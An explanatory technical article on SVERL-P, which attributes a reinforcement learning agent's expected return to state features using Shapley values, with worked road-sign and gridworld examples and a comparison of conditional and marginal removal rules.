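# Performance-based feature attribution in reinforcement learning: how much each state variable contributes to expected return

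## What does it mean for a state variable to contribute to an agent's return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it reward. The agent chooses each action based on a description of its situation, which usually consists of several values, such as a position, a speed, or the contents of a square on a game board. Performance-based feature attribution explains such an agent by giving each value a share of the reward the agent can expect to collect. It finds the shares by working out how well the agent would do with some of the values hidden. The operator of a self-driving vehicle, for example, might use it to learn which observed features of the road system matter most to the vehicle's driving, and then spend money on improving those features.

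That example comes from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023). Its method, SVERL-P (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, with P for performance), is the best-developed one of its kind. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) reworks and widens the theory.

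### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The agent then receives a reward, a number that may be negative. A state consists of $n$ state features, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and $\mathcal{F} = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of their indices.

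A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. The definitions below apply to any policy, good or poor.

The return from step $t$ onwards is the total of all later rewards,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the quantity of interest is the expected return. The value function records it for every state:

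$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,].$$

One more object comes up throughout. The occupancy distribution $p^\pi(s)$ is the share of its decisions that the agent makes in state $s$ when it follows $\pi$. (The 2025 paper calls it the steady-state distribution.)

### A vehicle and two road signs

The running example in Beechey and colleagues (2025) is a self-driving vehicle that crosses a city by reading road signs. Each sign shows a direction and a distance to the destination, which are the two state features. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, so the state is (R, 10). The vehicle turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and shows 2 miles, so the state is (L, 2). It turns left and arrives. Each action gives a reward of −1, reaching the destination adds 10, and there is no discounting. A right turn at the second junction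 would lead the vehicle off the map, which ends the trip without the 10.

From (L, 2) the vehicle takes one more action and collects the prize, so the expected return is $V^\pi = -1 + 10 = 9$. From (R, 10) it takes two, so $V^\pi = 8$. The vehicle makes one decision at each junction per trip, so the occupancy distribution gives each state probability 0.5.

If the first sign is covered and the vehicle picks a turn at random, it goes left half the time. The left turn leads to the goal by another route of the same length, so the vehicle earns 8 either way. If the second sign is covered instead, the vehicle still earns 9 half the time, but drives off the map for −1 the other half, so it averages 4. The second sign therefore contributes 5 to the vehicle's return and the first contributes nothing, even though the vehicle followed both.

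Beechey and colleagues made the same point in 2023 with the example of a single junction, where a vehicle turns left if it sees a sign and right if it does not. The sign leads the vehicle to turn left, but the vehicle does not need it to perform well because both turns are optimal.

The sign can also help someone predict the return without steering. If a passenger knows only that the two junctions come up equally often, the best guess of the return from the current junction is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. A passenger who reads "10 miles" on the sign can lower that guess to 8, but reading it changes neither the route nor the return.

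| | Sign hidden | Sign visible |
|---|---|---|
| (R, 10): probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 |
| (R, 10): return the vehicle achieves | 8 | 8 |
| (R, 10): passenger's estimate of the return | 8.5 | 8 |
| (L, 2): probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 |
| (L, 2): return the vehicle achieves | 4 | 9 |
| (L, 2): passenger's estimate of the return | 8.5 | 9 |

The question "how much does the sign matter?" therefore has at least three answers, which at the first junction are an increase of a half, no change, and a decrease of a half. The 2025 framework names the three kinds of attribution, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses the same names. Behaviour attribution divides the probability of an action among the state variables. Outcome attribution divides the return that the agent actually achieves, and prediction attribution divides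 an estimate of that return, made by either the agent or an observer. Performance-based attribution is outcome attribution with expected return as the outcome. Before 2023, most researchers who applied Shapley values to agents explained policies or value functions, which is behaviour or prediction attribution rather than outcome attribution.

### Features that overlap

So far we have hidden the whole sign. To credit direction and distance separately, the natural approach is to hide one, leave the other visible, and measure how much return the vehicle loses.

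This method fails at the second junction. Suppose the vehicle turns left if it sees either a left arrow or a distance of 2 miles, and guesses only when it sees neither. (Finding out what a trained agent would do with half a sign is a separate problem.) The vehicle still earns 9 when only one feature is hidden, so each feature scores zero, even though the two together contribute 5 to the expected return.

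Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, found the same fault in methods for explaining classifiers. They illustrate it with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. The result is still 1 if either value is masked alone, so by the hide-one test neither value has anything to do with the result, which is absurd. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021), a paper on language models, describes the same problem with this test, using its common name, leave-one-out. Two parts that play an identical and critical role both score zero whenever one of them would have been enough.

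The reverse test, which starts from a blank sign and reveals one feature, gives too much credit. Revealing either direction or distance raises the return from 4 to 9, so each feature is credited with 5. The credits total 10, but revealing both features raises the return by only 5. Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If the vehicle had needed both features to tell left from right, hiding either one would have lowered the return by 5, and the credits would again have totaled 10.

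In every case, how much a feature adds depends on which other features the agent can already see. There is no reason to prefer any single comparison, so a method has to make many and needs a rule for combining the results.

### The Shapley value

The rule that SVERL-P uses comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who achieve something jointly might divide the proceeds. A game there consists of a set of players and a characteristic function $v$, which gives every coalition $C$ (every subset of the players) the value $v(C)$ that its members could achieve alone. For an agent the players are the features, a coalition is the subset of features that the agent may see, and $v(C)$ is the expected return that it achieves with only those visible. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

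$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $C$, which is the value with $i$ minus the value without it. If the players enter a room one at a time, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, the fraction in front of the brackets is the probability that $i$ arrives to find exactly the members of $C$ already there. This is because the members of $C$ can enter before $i$ in $|C|!$ different orders, and the remaining players can enter after $i$ in $(n - |C| - 1)!$ orders. A Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

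Beechey and colleagues use the example of a parliament with 100 members. Two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, everyone votes with their party, and a bill needs a simple majority. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can, since even 49 + 2 = 51 is a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the first adds 0, the second adds 1 by completing a majority, and the third adds 0 because the coalition already has one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

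The formula gives the same result. For the small party, the empty coalition has weight 1/3 and a gain of 0. Each coalition of one large party has weight 1/6 and a gain of 1, and the coalition of both large parties has weight 1/3 and a gain of 0. The weighted gains sum to 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, so the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as a party with 49. Leave-one-out would assign every party 0, because any two can pass the bill without the third.

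At the second junction, direction and distance can be added in only two orders. If direction is added first, it raises the return from 4 to 9, and distance then adds nothing. In the other order, distance raises it from 4 to 9 and direction adds nothing. Each variable's average contribution is therefore 2.5, and the two add up to the 5 that the sign is worth. The same calculation works for "1 OR 1". With both values masked, the chance of a 1 is 3/4, so revealing both adds 1/4, and each value is credited with 1/8.

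But the shares depend heavily on $v$. Take a second vehicle that uses only the arrow and guesses when the arrow is missing. At (L, 2), its return is 9 with the arrow visible and 4 without it, whether or not the distance is visible. Direction now gets all 5 and distance gets 0, even though this vehicle makes the same two turns as the first whenever it sees the full signs.

### Four axioms

The standard defence of averaging over orders is that the resulting rule, the Shapley value, is the only one that meets four fairness conditions.

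Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the difference between the return with all features and the return with none: $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset)$. Game theorists usually set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero because a game without players produces nothing, but an agent that sees no features still acts and earns a return. At the second junction that return is 4, so the shares sum to 5, not the full return of 9.

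Symmetry requires that two features receive equal shares if their marginal contributions are equal for every coalition that contains neither. Nullity requires that a feature receive a share of zero if its marginal contribution to every coalition is zero.

Linearity requires that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two: $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(v)$. It is the hardest of the four to see as a matter of fairness, but it guarantees, for example, that averaging a feature's shares over many states gives the same answer as averaging the games first and then computing the feature's share.

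All four conditions are needed to single out the Shapley value. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) compares it with equal division, which splits the total equally among the players. Equal division satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but not nullity. For the vehicle that uses only the arrow, it would assign 2.5 to a distance reading that the vehicle never uses. Equal division is therefore a counterexample to the 2025 SVERL paper's remark that nullity follows from the other three axioms. The error doesn't affect the SVERL method, which assumes all four. The 2026 paper also replaces nullity with a weaker condition on players who add nothing. The solutions are then all mixtures $\alpha \cdot \text{(equal division)} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{(Shapley)}$, where $\alpha$ is any real number.

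Accounts of Shapley's original paper mention three axioms instead of four, but the requirements are the same. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives the original efficiency axiom, which requires any group of players who account for the whole value of the game to share all of it among themselves. A player who never adds anything must then get zero, because the other players form such a group and share the full amount, so no separate axiom is needed for that case.

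In economics, nullity is disputable because it denies any share to people who produce nothing. This objection has little force here because a distance reading, unlike a person, doesn't need a share to live on. A more serious limit is that the axioms single out one way of dividing $v$ but don't settle what $v$ should be. The two vehicles at (L, 2) show how much the attribution depends on that choice.

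### Contributing and being needed

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, describes SVERL-P as a method for answering the question "which observation features does the agent rely on most for its performance?" An agent can rely on a feature in this sense without needing it. For the vehicle that can work from either the distances or the arrows, distance has a share of 2.5, but the vehicle's return would not fall if a road authority painted over the distances and left the arrows.

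Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, distinguish the question of whether a feature contributes from the question of whether it is redundant. In their example, a first variable drives a second, the second drives a third, and only the third directly affects the result. Once the third is known, the other two add no information. Their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for the third, because in some orders they are added before the third and act as proxies for it. Averaging over orders is meant to give this credit, and it is also why direction and distance did not each score zero. A positive Shapley value means that a feature raises the return on average, across all the sets of features that the agent might already have. Leave-one-out correctly measures whether the agent could do without the feature when it has all the others.

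### From games to agents

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley derived the Shapley value for games in general. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used it to explain supervised models, which learn from examples to predict a label or a number. Lundberg and Lee followed with SHAP, now a popular software package, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Beechey and colleagues (2023) extended the Shapley value to an agent's return, in a local and a global form.

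A feature's local contribution is its share of the expected return from one state when features are hidden from the agent in that state only. Its global contribution is its share when features are hidden in every state, averaged over states according to the occupancy distribution.

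## How can a variable be taken away from an agent that was trained to see it?

A Shapley value requires the agent's expected return for every coalition, including those in which the agent sees only part of the state. A trained policy isn't enough to calculate the returns for these partial states, because it gives action probabilities only for complete ones. *ReShap* (2026), a method for distilling a trained policy into a more readable one, starts from this problem and from the concern that crude masking could produce states unlike any the agent has met. A removal rule is an assumption about how the agent would act if it saw only some of the variables.

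### What changes and what stays the same

Hiding a feature changes what the agent observes but not the environment. Covering a car's speedometer, for example, does not slow the car, and its stopping distance still depends on its actual speed.

The rewards and transition probabilities of the Markov decision process still depend on the full state $s$, but a partial-information policy $\pi_C$ replaces $\pi$. This policy can depend on $s$ only through $s_C$, the values of the features in the coalition $C$.

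Removing a variable changes the agent's input, not the variable's true value. Changing the true distance from 2 miles to 10 would mean moving the vehicle, and its return would then fall because the trip is longer, however well it drove. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the inputs to an algorithm. Because removal changes only the inputs, a feature can affect what happens and still receive no credit if, as *BXRL* points out, knowing it does not help the agent decide.

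### Conditional removal

SVERL-P uses conditional removal, which averages the agent's own behaviour over the states that match what it can still see:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

The sum runs over all non-terminal states $s'$, and $\pi(a \mid s')$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in $s'$ when it sees everything. The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s'$, given that it sees $s_C$. Bayes's rule derives it from the occupancy distribution:

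$$p^\pi(s' \mid s_C) = \frac{p^\pi(s')}{\sum_{s'':\, s''_C = s_C} p^\pi(s'')} \quad \text{if } s'_C = s_C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In effect, the agent picks a state at random from those it usually visits that match the visible values, and acts as it would there. If it sees every feature, only the current state matches, so $\pi_C$ is $\pi$. If it sees none, every state matches, so $\pi_C$ is the agent's average behaviour.

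Beechey and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves clockwise around four squares, spending equal time in each. Each square has a number and a colour, and squares 3 and 4 are both green. The agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4. In square 3, if the agent sees only the number, it always goes north. If it sees only the colour, it could be in either green square, so it goes north or west with probability 0.5 each. If it sees neither, it picks each of the four directions with probability 0.25.

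### The closest policy to the original

Averaging might look like an arbitrary choice, but the 2025 framework gives a reason for it. Of all the policies that depend only on the visible features, $\pi_C$ deviates least from the original in mean squared error. For each action $a$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(a \mid S) - g(a \mid S_C))^2\big]$$

over all policies $g$ that see only $S_C$. The state $S$ follows the occupancy distribution, so the states that the agent visits often count most.

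The proof rests on a familiar property of the mean. A policy that sees only $S_C$ must give $a$ the same probability in all states that look alike. For each observation, the task is therefore to find the single number with the smallest average squared distance from a list of numbers, and that number is the weighted mean of the list. In symbols, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - \pi_C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_C - g)^2\big].$$

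The cross-term is zero because the deviations of $\pi$ from $\pi_C$ average to zero within each group of look-alike states. The first part doesn't depend on $g$, and the second part is zero when $g = \pi_C$. In the green squares, for example, the original probabilities of going north are 1 and 0. A constant probability of 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while always going north gives 0.5.

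This argument doesn't depend on rewards, so it holds for bad policies as well as good ones. For the same reason, $\pi_C$ need not be the best way to act on partial information. Suppose that only the sign at the current junction is blank. A vehicle that always turned left at a blank sign would lose nothing, since either turn is fine at the first junction and left is correct at the second. But $\pi_C$ turns left only half the time, because the vehicle it imitates does. It therefore loses 5 at the second junction, which a better policy could avoid without seeing the sign.

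The rule needs adjusting when some actions are unavailable in the current state. In noughts and crosses, an agent that cannot see the centre square averages over boards including some where the centre is free, so it may give some probability to marking a centre that is already full. Beechey and colleagues set the probabilities of unavailable actions to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the last is unavailable, the others become 0.625 and 0.375. The result about the closest policy doesn't cover this rescaled version, which depends on which actions are available as well as on the visible features.

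### Retraining, placeholders and masked training

An older approach is to train a new model for each set of visible features. Early users of Shapley values in supervised learning did this, as Beechey and colleagues described in 2023. It requires training $2^n$ models for $n$ features, so a Minesweeper board of 16 squares would require 65,536 agents.

Retraining has other problems besides the computation it takes. With features hidden, different states look the same, and learning may never converge. Even when it does, the new agent has solved a different problem. If the original agent was poor, its replacement might do better with less information. An agent trained with a blank sign at the second junction would learn to turn left there and still get a return of 9, so the sign would receive no credit. Retraining measures how useful the information is to an agent that learns without it, but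 we learn little from it about the existing agent.

Another option is to overwrite hidden values with a fixed placeholder such as 0. This requires no new training, but the agent never learned that the placeholder means "unknown", so it can mistake a distance of 0 miles for arrival. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defends a version of this rule for prediction models, in which the missing values come from a comparison input, called the baseline, that the user chooses. Features that the model never uses get an attribution of zero. The user can also choose a baseline that suits the question. For example, to explain why a bank refused someone a loan, the user can give the baseline the applicant's own age, so that none of the refusal is attributed to something the applicant can't change. But the attributions depend on the baseline, and Sundararajan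 and Najmi acknowledge that there is sometimes no compelling reason to prefer one baseline to another.

Agents can also learn during training what missing information looks like. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) did this with Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four. They trained one agent with full information and two with the colours of randomly chosen pieces hidden. These two could still see which squares were full, so they could always find a legal move. The share of hidden colours varied randomly from turn to turn, between 0 and 50% for one agent and between 0 and 100% for the other.

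Training with hidden colours made the agents weaker. With all colours visible, the full-information agent won 93.6% of its games against a search program that could simulate 1,000 games. The agent trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66%, and the one trained with up to all of them hidden won 46.9%. In a 41-move game between two perfect players, the first two agents each ranked the best move first 39 times, and the third 29 times.

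Wäldchen and colleagues then computed Shapley values for the probability of the agent's preferred move, which is behaviour attribution. They tested these values on 500 final positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move, by checking whether the three highest-scoring pieces were the ones the move completed into a line of four. When they used only coalitions with at least half the colours visible, the method generally found two or more of the three pieces in at least 75% of positions. Including coalitions with fewer visible colours made the results worse. In many positions the third agent's output became essentially random once more than half the colours were missing, even though it had trained on such boards. This may be because the best move is ill-defined when so little is visible, and training did too little to push the agent towards spreading probability evenly over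 the moves.

Beechey and colleagues object that limiting the number of hidden features defeats the purpose of Shapley values, since a feature's importance may appear only when enough others are hidden. This is a fair criticism of the values from half-visible boards, which no longer satisfy efficiency, but it doesn't apply to the third agent, whose problem was erratic play. A more basic limit is that masked training produces a new and weaker agent, so the explanation describes that agent instead of the original. Beechey and Şimşek avoid this by leaving the agent unchanged and training a separate network to approximate $\pi_C$ by imitating the agent from masked inputs.

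### How much depends on the rule

Beechey and colleagues show why this matters with the two road-sign vehicles. Agent A uses only the arrow, while Agent B can use either the arrow or the distance. Both make the same turns when the sign is complete, so they represent two assumptions about how one policy acts when part of the sign is hidden. At the second junction, (L, 2), these assumptions give the following returns and shares.

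| At (L, 2) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Return with both features visible | 9 | 9 |
| Return with direction only | 9 | 9 |
| Return with distance only | 4 | 9 |
| Return with neither | 4 | 4 |
| Direction's share | 5 | 2.5 |
| Distance's share | 0 | 2.5 |

For Agent A, direction adds 5 whether it comes first or second, but for Agent B, whichever feature comes first adds the 5. The assumption makes no difference at the first junction, because both turns earn 8.

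Conditional removal gives Agent B's figures. The vehicle meets only two signs, so either value is enough to tell which one it is facing. Conditional removal would therefore attribute 2.5 to the distance even if the vehicle's software ignored it.

Marginal removal can tell such vehicles apart. It keeps the visible values and fills in the hidden ones from a randomly drawn state, whether or not the two fit together:

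$$\pi_C^{\text{marg}}(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\pi(a \mid s_C, s'_{\bar C}),$$

where $s'_{\bar C}$ stands for the values in $s'$ of the features outside $C$. If the vehicle at (L, 2) sees only the distance, the rule supplies a left arrow half the time and a right arrow the other half. The second combination, (R, 2), appears on no sign in the city. The vehicle itself remains at the real junction, and only its policy receives the impossible sign. A neural network will produce an action for that input as for any other, but nothing in the vehicle's experience has tested it.

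The shares at (L, 2) now depend on how the policy responds to the two mismatched signs, (R, 2) and (L, 10).

| Response to mismatched signs | Marginal removal: direction, distance | Conditional removal: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Follows the distance | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Turns at random | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The vehicles in the three rows drive identically on every real sign. In the last row, a vehicle that sees one feature turns left three-quarters of the time, for a return of $0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 6.5$. Each feature therefore adds 2.5 whether it comes first or second.

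### The dispute over conditional and marginal removal

Researchers who explain supervised models have argued over these two rules for years. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal in 2017, but it was hard to compute, so they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with marginal removal. Researchers who applied SHAP to agents kept that assumption, as Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023.

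Janzing and colleagues argued that the definition was wrong and that its approximation, marginal removal, was right. Their example was the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. The two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. The expected output is 1/2 when neither input is known. Under conditional removal, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$ too, so the expected output rises to 1. The second input therefore adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 1/4 (in general, $x_1/2 - 1/4$). Under marginal removal, learning $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the second input gets 0 and the first gets the whole 1/2.

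The argument for marginal removal is causal. To find out how an input affects the output, one should set that input by hand and let the others vary as they normally would. Marginal removal does this, whereas conditional removal also changes the distribution assumed for the other inputs.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional removal gave credit to all seven. Somebody checking whether a model ignores a patient's sex, for example, could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

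Conditional removal often splits credit equally. This happens when each of an input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, so that any one of them identifies the input. Whichever feature comes first then collects all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same share. The input (L, 2) is an example, because the left arrow and the 2-mile reading appear only there. An agent with very precise sensors might have the same problem in every state, because its exact speed or position may never recur. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the shares then depend on how near a match has to be.

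In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla, Begley and colleagues (2020) object that marginal removal splices unrelated data points together. To hide part of a handwritten digit, it fills the gap with pixels from other digits, so the model has to classify an unrealistic image. They accept splicing only when the features are independent. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional rule, adds that a model's output for implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance. Such output is also easy to tamper with, and Wäldchen and colleagues cite several demonstrations that someone can hide a model's bias from explanation methods by changing only its responses to unrealistic inputs.

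Much of the disagreement arises because marginal removal shows which inputs the policy's formula uses, while conditional removal shows which information its behaviour varies with. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes a similar distinction when it criticises the marginal and baseline rules for overemphasising a model's algebraic structure at the expense of its statistical structure.

For agents, Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal and give two reasons. The first is that learned models tend to use every available feature to some degree, so it matters little which rule gives an unused feature exactly zero. This is not very convincing, because if a policy hardly used the distance, the distance's share would be close to zero under marginal removal but still 2.5 under conditional removal. The second and better reason is that nobody can interpret a change in behaviour that comes from querying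 the policy on a state that doesn't exist. The effect on return can be large, since an arbitrary response to the sign (R, 2) can turn a return of 9 into −1. Beechey and colleagues still leave the choice to the user, and their framework works with either rule.

In supervised learning, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, though the underlying objections remain. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* reports no consensus and shows that an adversary can manipulate both kinds of rule where data are sparse. Two of Janzing's co-authors have since moved towards a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) acknowledges that marginal methods are sensitive to behaviour outside the data, but finds that conditional methods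 depend too heavily on the data distribution.

Shapley's theorem can't settle the matter, since Agent A's shares and Agent B's both satisfy all four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of removal rules makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes a little too far, since only one division satisfies the axioms once the removal rule is fixed. But the axioms apply to the game and not directly to the policy, so nullity does not guarantee a share of zero for a feature that the policy ignores. An unused distance reading can therefore receive 2.5 without breaking any axiom.

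### Two gaps in conditional removal

Conditional removal is undefined when no state that the agent visits matches $s_C$, because the denominator in the weights is then zero. This can't happen in a state that the agent normally visits, because the state matches itself. But a user may want to explain a state that the agent normally avoids, and an agent with features hidden everywhere may stray from its usual route into states where even the visible values are new to it. In large environments, good policies usually visit only a small fraction of the states, which leaves many unfamiliar ones to stray into. A network that approximates $\pi_C$ will still produce probabilities in such states, but Beechey and Şimşek prove that it can learn the exact values only for states that the agent visits.

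Conditional removal also gives the agent no memory from which to infer what is missing. A driver who found the second sign blank would remember passing the first, realise that this must be the second junction, and turn left. The partial-information policy depends only on what is visible now, so it guesses and averages 4. The original policy did not need memory because the complete state contained everything relevant to the decision, but this is no longer true when features are hidden.

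This matters most for variables that an agent could reconstruct from its recent past. A robot without a speed reading could estimate its speed from two successive positions. Under conditional removal, however, it acts as if its speed could be any of those it usually has at its current position. The speed reading may therefore get credit for much more return than a robot with memory would lose if its speed sensor failed.

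## How is a variable's contribution in a single state calculated?

A removal rule specifies how the agent acts on partial information. To calculate a contribution, we also have to decide in which states it acts that way. In the local form of SVERL-P, it does so only in the state the user wants to explain.

### The local characteristic function

Let $s$ be the state to explain. For a coalition $C$, the agent follows the policy

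$$\hat\pi_{s,C}(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_C(a \mid s) & \text{if } s_t = s, \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_C$ comes from conditional removal or another rule. The value of the coalition is the expected return from $s$ under this policy:

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_{s,C}}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,].$$

Beechey and colleagues introduced this characteristic function in 2023 and kept it in the 2025 framework. The Shapley formula turns its $2^n$ values into one local contribution per feature. The condition $s_t = s$ applies at every time step, so the agent loses access to the same features each time it returns to $s$, which has a large effect on the resulting values.

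The calculation leaves the other states alone so that it attributes to the features of $s$ only the effects of what happens in $s$. Beechey and colleagues argue that if the environment and the policy elsewhere stay fixed, any change in return must come from a change in how the agent acts in $s$. In the road sign example, the vehicle still earns 8 from the first junction when only the first sign is covered. If the second sign were blank as well, a vehicle that turned right at the first junction would average only $-1 + 4 = 3$, and the calculation would attribute the loss at the second junction to the first sign's features.

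By the efficiency axiom, the local contributions add up to

$$\sum_i \phi_i(v_s) = v_s(\mathcal{F}) - v_s(\emptyset) = V^\pi(s) - v_s(\emptyset),$$

which is the return with everything visible in $s$ minus the return with nothing visible in $s$. This total can be tiny in a state with a high return, if the agent would do nearly as well there by guessing. It can also be negative, because an agent that acts badly in $s$ may do better by falling back on its average behaviour.

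*BXRL* replaces return with an arbitrary measure of the agent's behaviour and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

### A five-state gridworld

Beechey and colleagues work through the local calculation on a small grid. Beechey and Şimşek give the grid's exact layout in a later paper. North is up, and the two features are the agent's coordinates, $x$ and $y$.

| | $x = 1$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
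| $y = 4$ | goal | goal |
| $y = 3$ | state 5 | state 4 |
| $y = 2$ | (no square) | state 3 |
| $y = 1$ | state 1 | state 2 |

Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching a goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. A move off the grid or into the missing square also gives −1 but leaves the agent where it was. Each episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The agent follows the optimal policy, which is to go East in state 1 and North everywhere else.

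The agent needs four moves from state 1, so its return is $10 - 4 = 6$. It needs three, two and one from states 2, 3 and 4, for returns of 7, 8 and 9. The occupancy distribution is calculated from one episode per starting square. Over these episodes, the agent makes seven decisions, one in state 1 and two in each of states 2, 3 and 4. The probabilities for states 1 to 4 are therefore 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7, and the probability for state 5 is 0 because the agent never visits it.

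Conditional removal gives the agent's behaviour for each coalition. If the agent sees neither coordinate, it goes East with probability 1/7 and North with probability 6/7. If it sees only $y = 1$, it could be in state 1 or state 2, and state 2 is twice as likely, so it goes East with probability 1/3. If it sees only $x = 1$, it must be in state 1, because it never visits the other square in that column. If it sees only $x = 2$, it could be in any of three states, but it goes North in all of them. The agent therefore picks the correct move with the following probabilities:

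| State (correct move) | Neither visible | $x$ only | $y$ only | Both visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (East) | 1/7 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 (North) | 6/7 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 (North) | 6/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (North) | 6/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The returns follow from counting tries. In all four states, the wrong move bumps the agent into an edge or the missing square, so it stays put, pays 1 and tries again with the same partial view. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of tries $T$ satisfies $T = 1 + (1 - p)T$, because the first try always costs a move and fails with probability $1 - p$. Hence $T = 1/p$. If the agent needs $k$ more moves after leaving the state, its expected return is

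$$10 - \frac{1}{p} - k.$$

In state 1, $k = 3$. An agent that sees neither coordinate needs seven tries on average, so its return is $10 - 7 - 3 = 0$. If it sees only $y$, it needs three tries, for a return of 4. If it sees $x$, with or without $y$, it needs one, for a return of 6. Each coordinate's contribution is the average of what it adds to the return when it is added first and when it is added second. For $x$, this is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4. For $y$, it is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2.

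The same steps give the other states.

| State | Neither visible | $x$ only | $y$ only | Both visible | Contribution of $x$ | Contribution of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| 3 | 7.83 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 8.83 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

In states 3 and 4, either coordinate is enough to find the correct move, so the two split the gain equally. The gain is only 1/6 because the agent usually moves North anyway. State 1 requires a different move, and the coordinates contribute the most there. Their contributions in state 1 add up to 6, which equals the full return only because the return with neither coordinate visible is zero. In state 2, the return is 7 but the contributions add up to 1/6.

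### Where a negative contribution comes from

In state 2, an agent that sees neither coordinate goes North six times out of seven. Once it learns that $y = 1$, it can rule out states 3 and 4, where North is correct. State 1 becomes more likely, so the agent goes North only two times out of three. The expected number of tries rises from 7/6 to 3/2, and the return falls from 6.83 to 6.5.

The variable $y$ contributes $-1/3$ if it comes first. If it comes second, it contributes nothing, because $x = 2$ is already enough to determine that the agent should go North. Its average contribution is $-1/6$. The variable $x$ contributes $1/6$ if it comes first and $1/2$ if it comes second, when it also reverses the loss caused by $y$. Its average contribution is $1/3$.

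The $y$ reading in state 2 is accurate, and the same reading helps in state 1, where seeing only $y = 1$ raises the return by 4. An agent that sees only $y = 1$ can't tell the two states apart, so it has to respond the same way in both, and a response that helps in one can hurt in the other. Removing the $y$ reading in state 2 wouldn't help an agent that also sees $x$, because it earns 7 with or without $y$.

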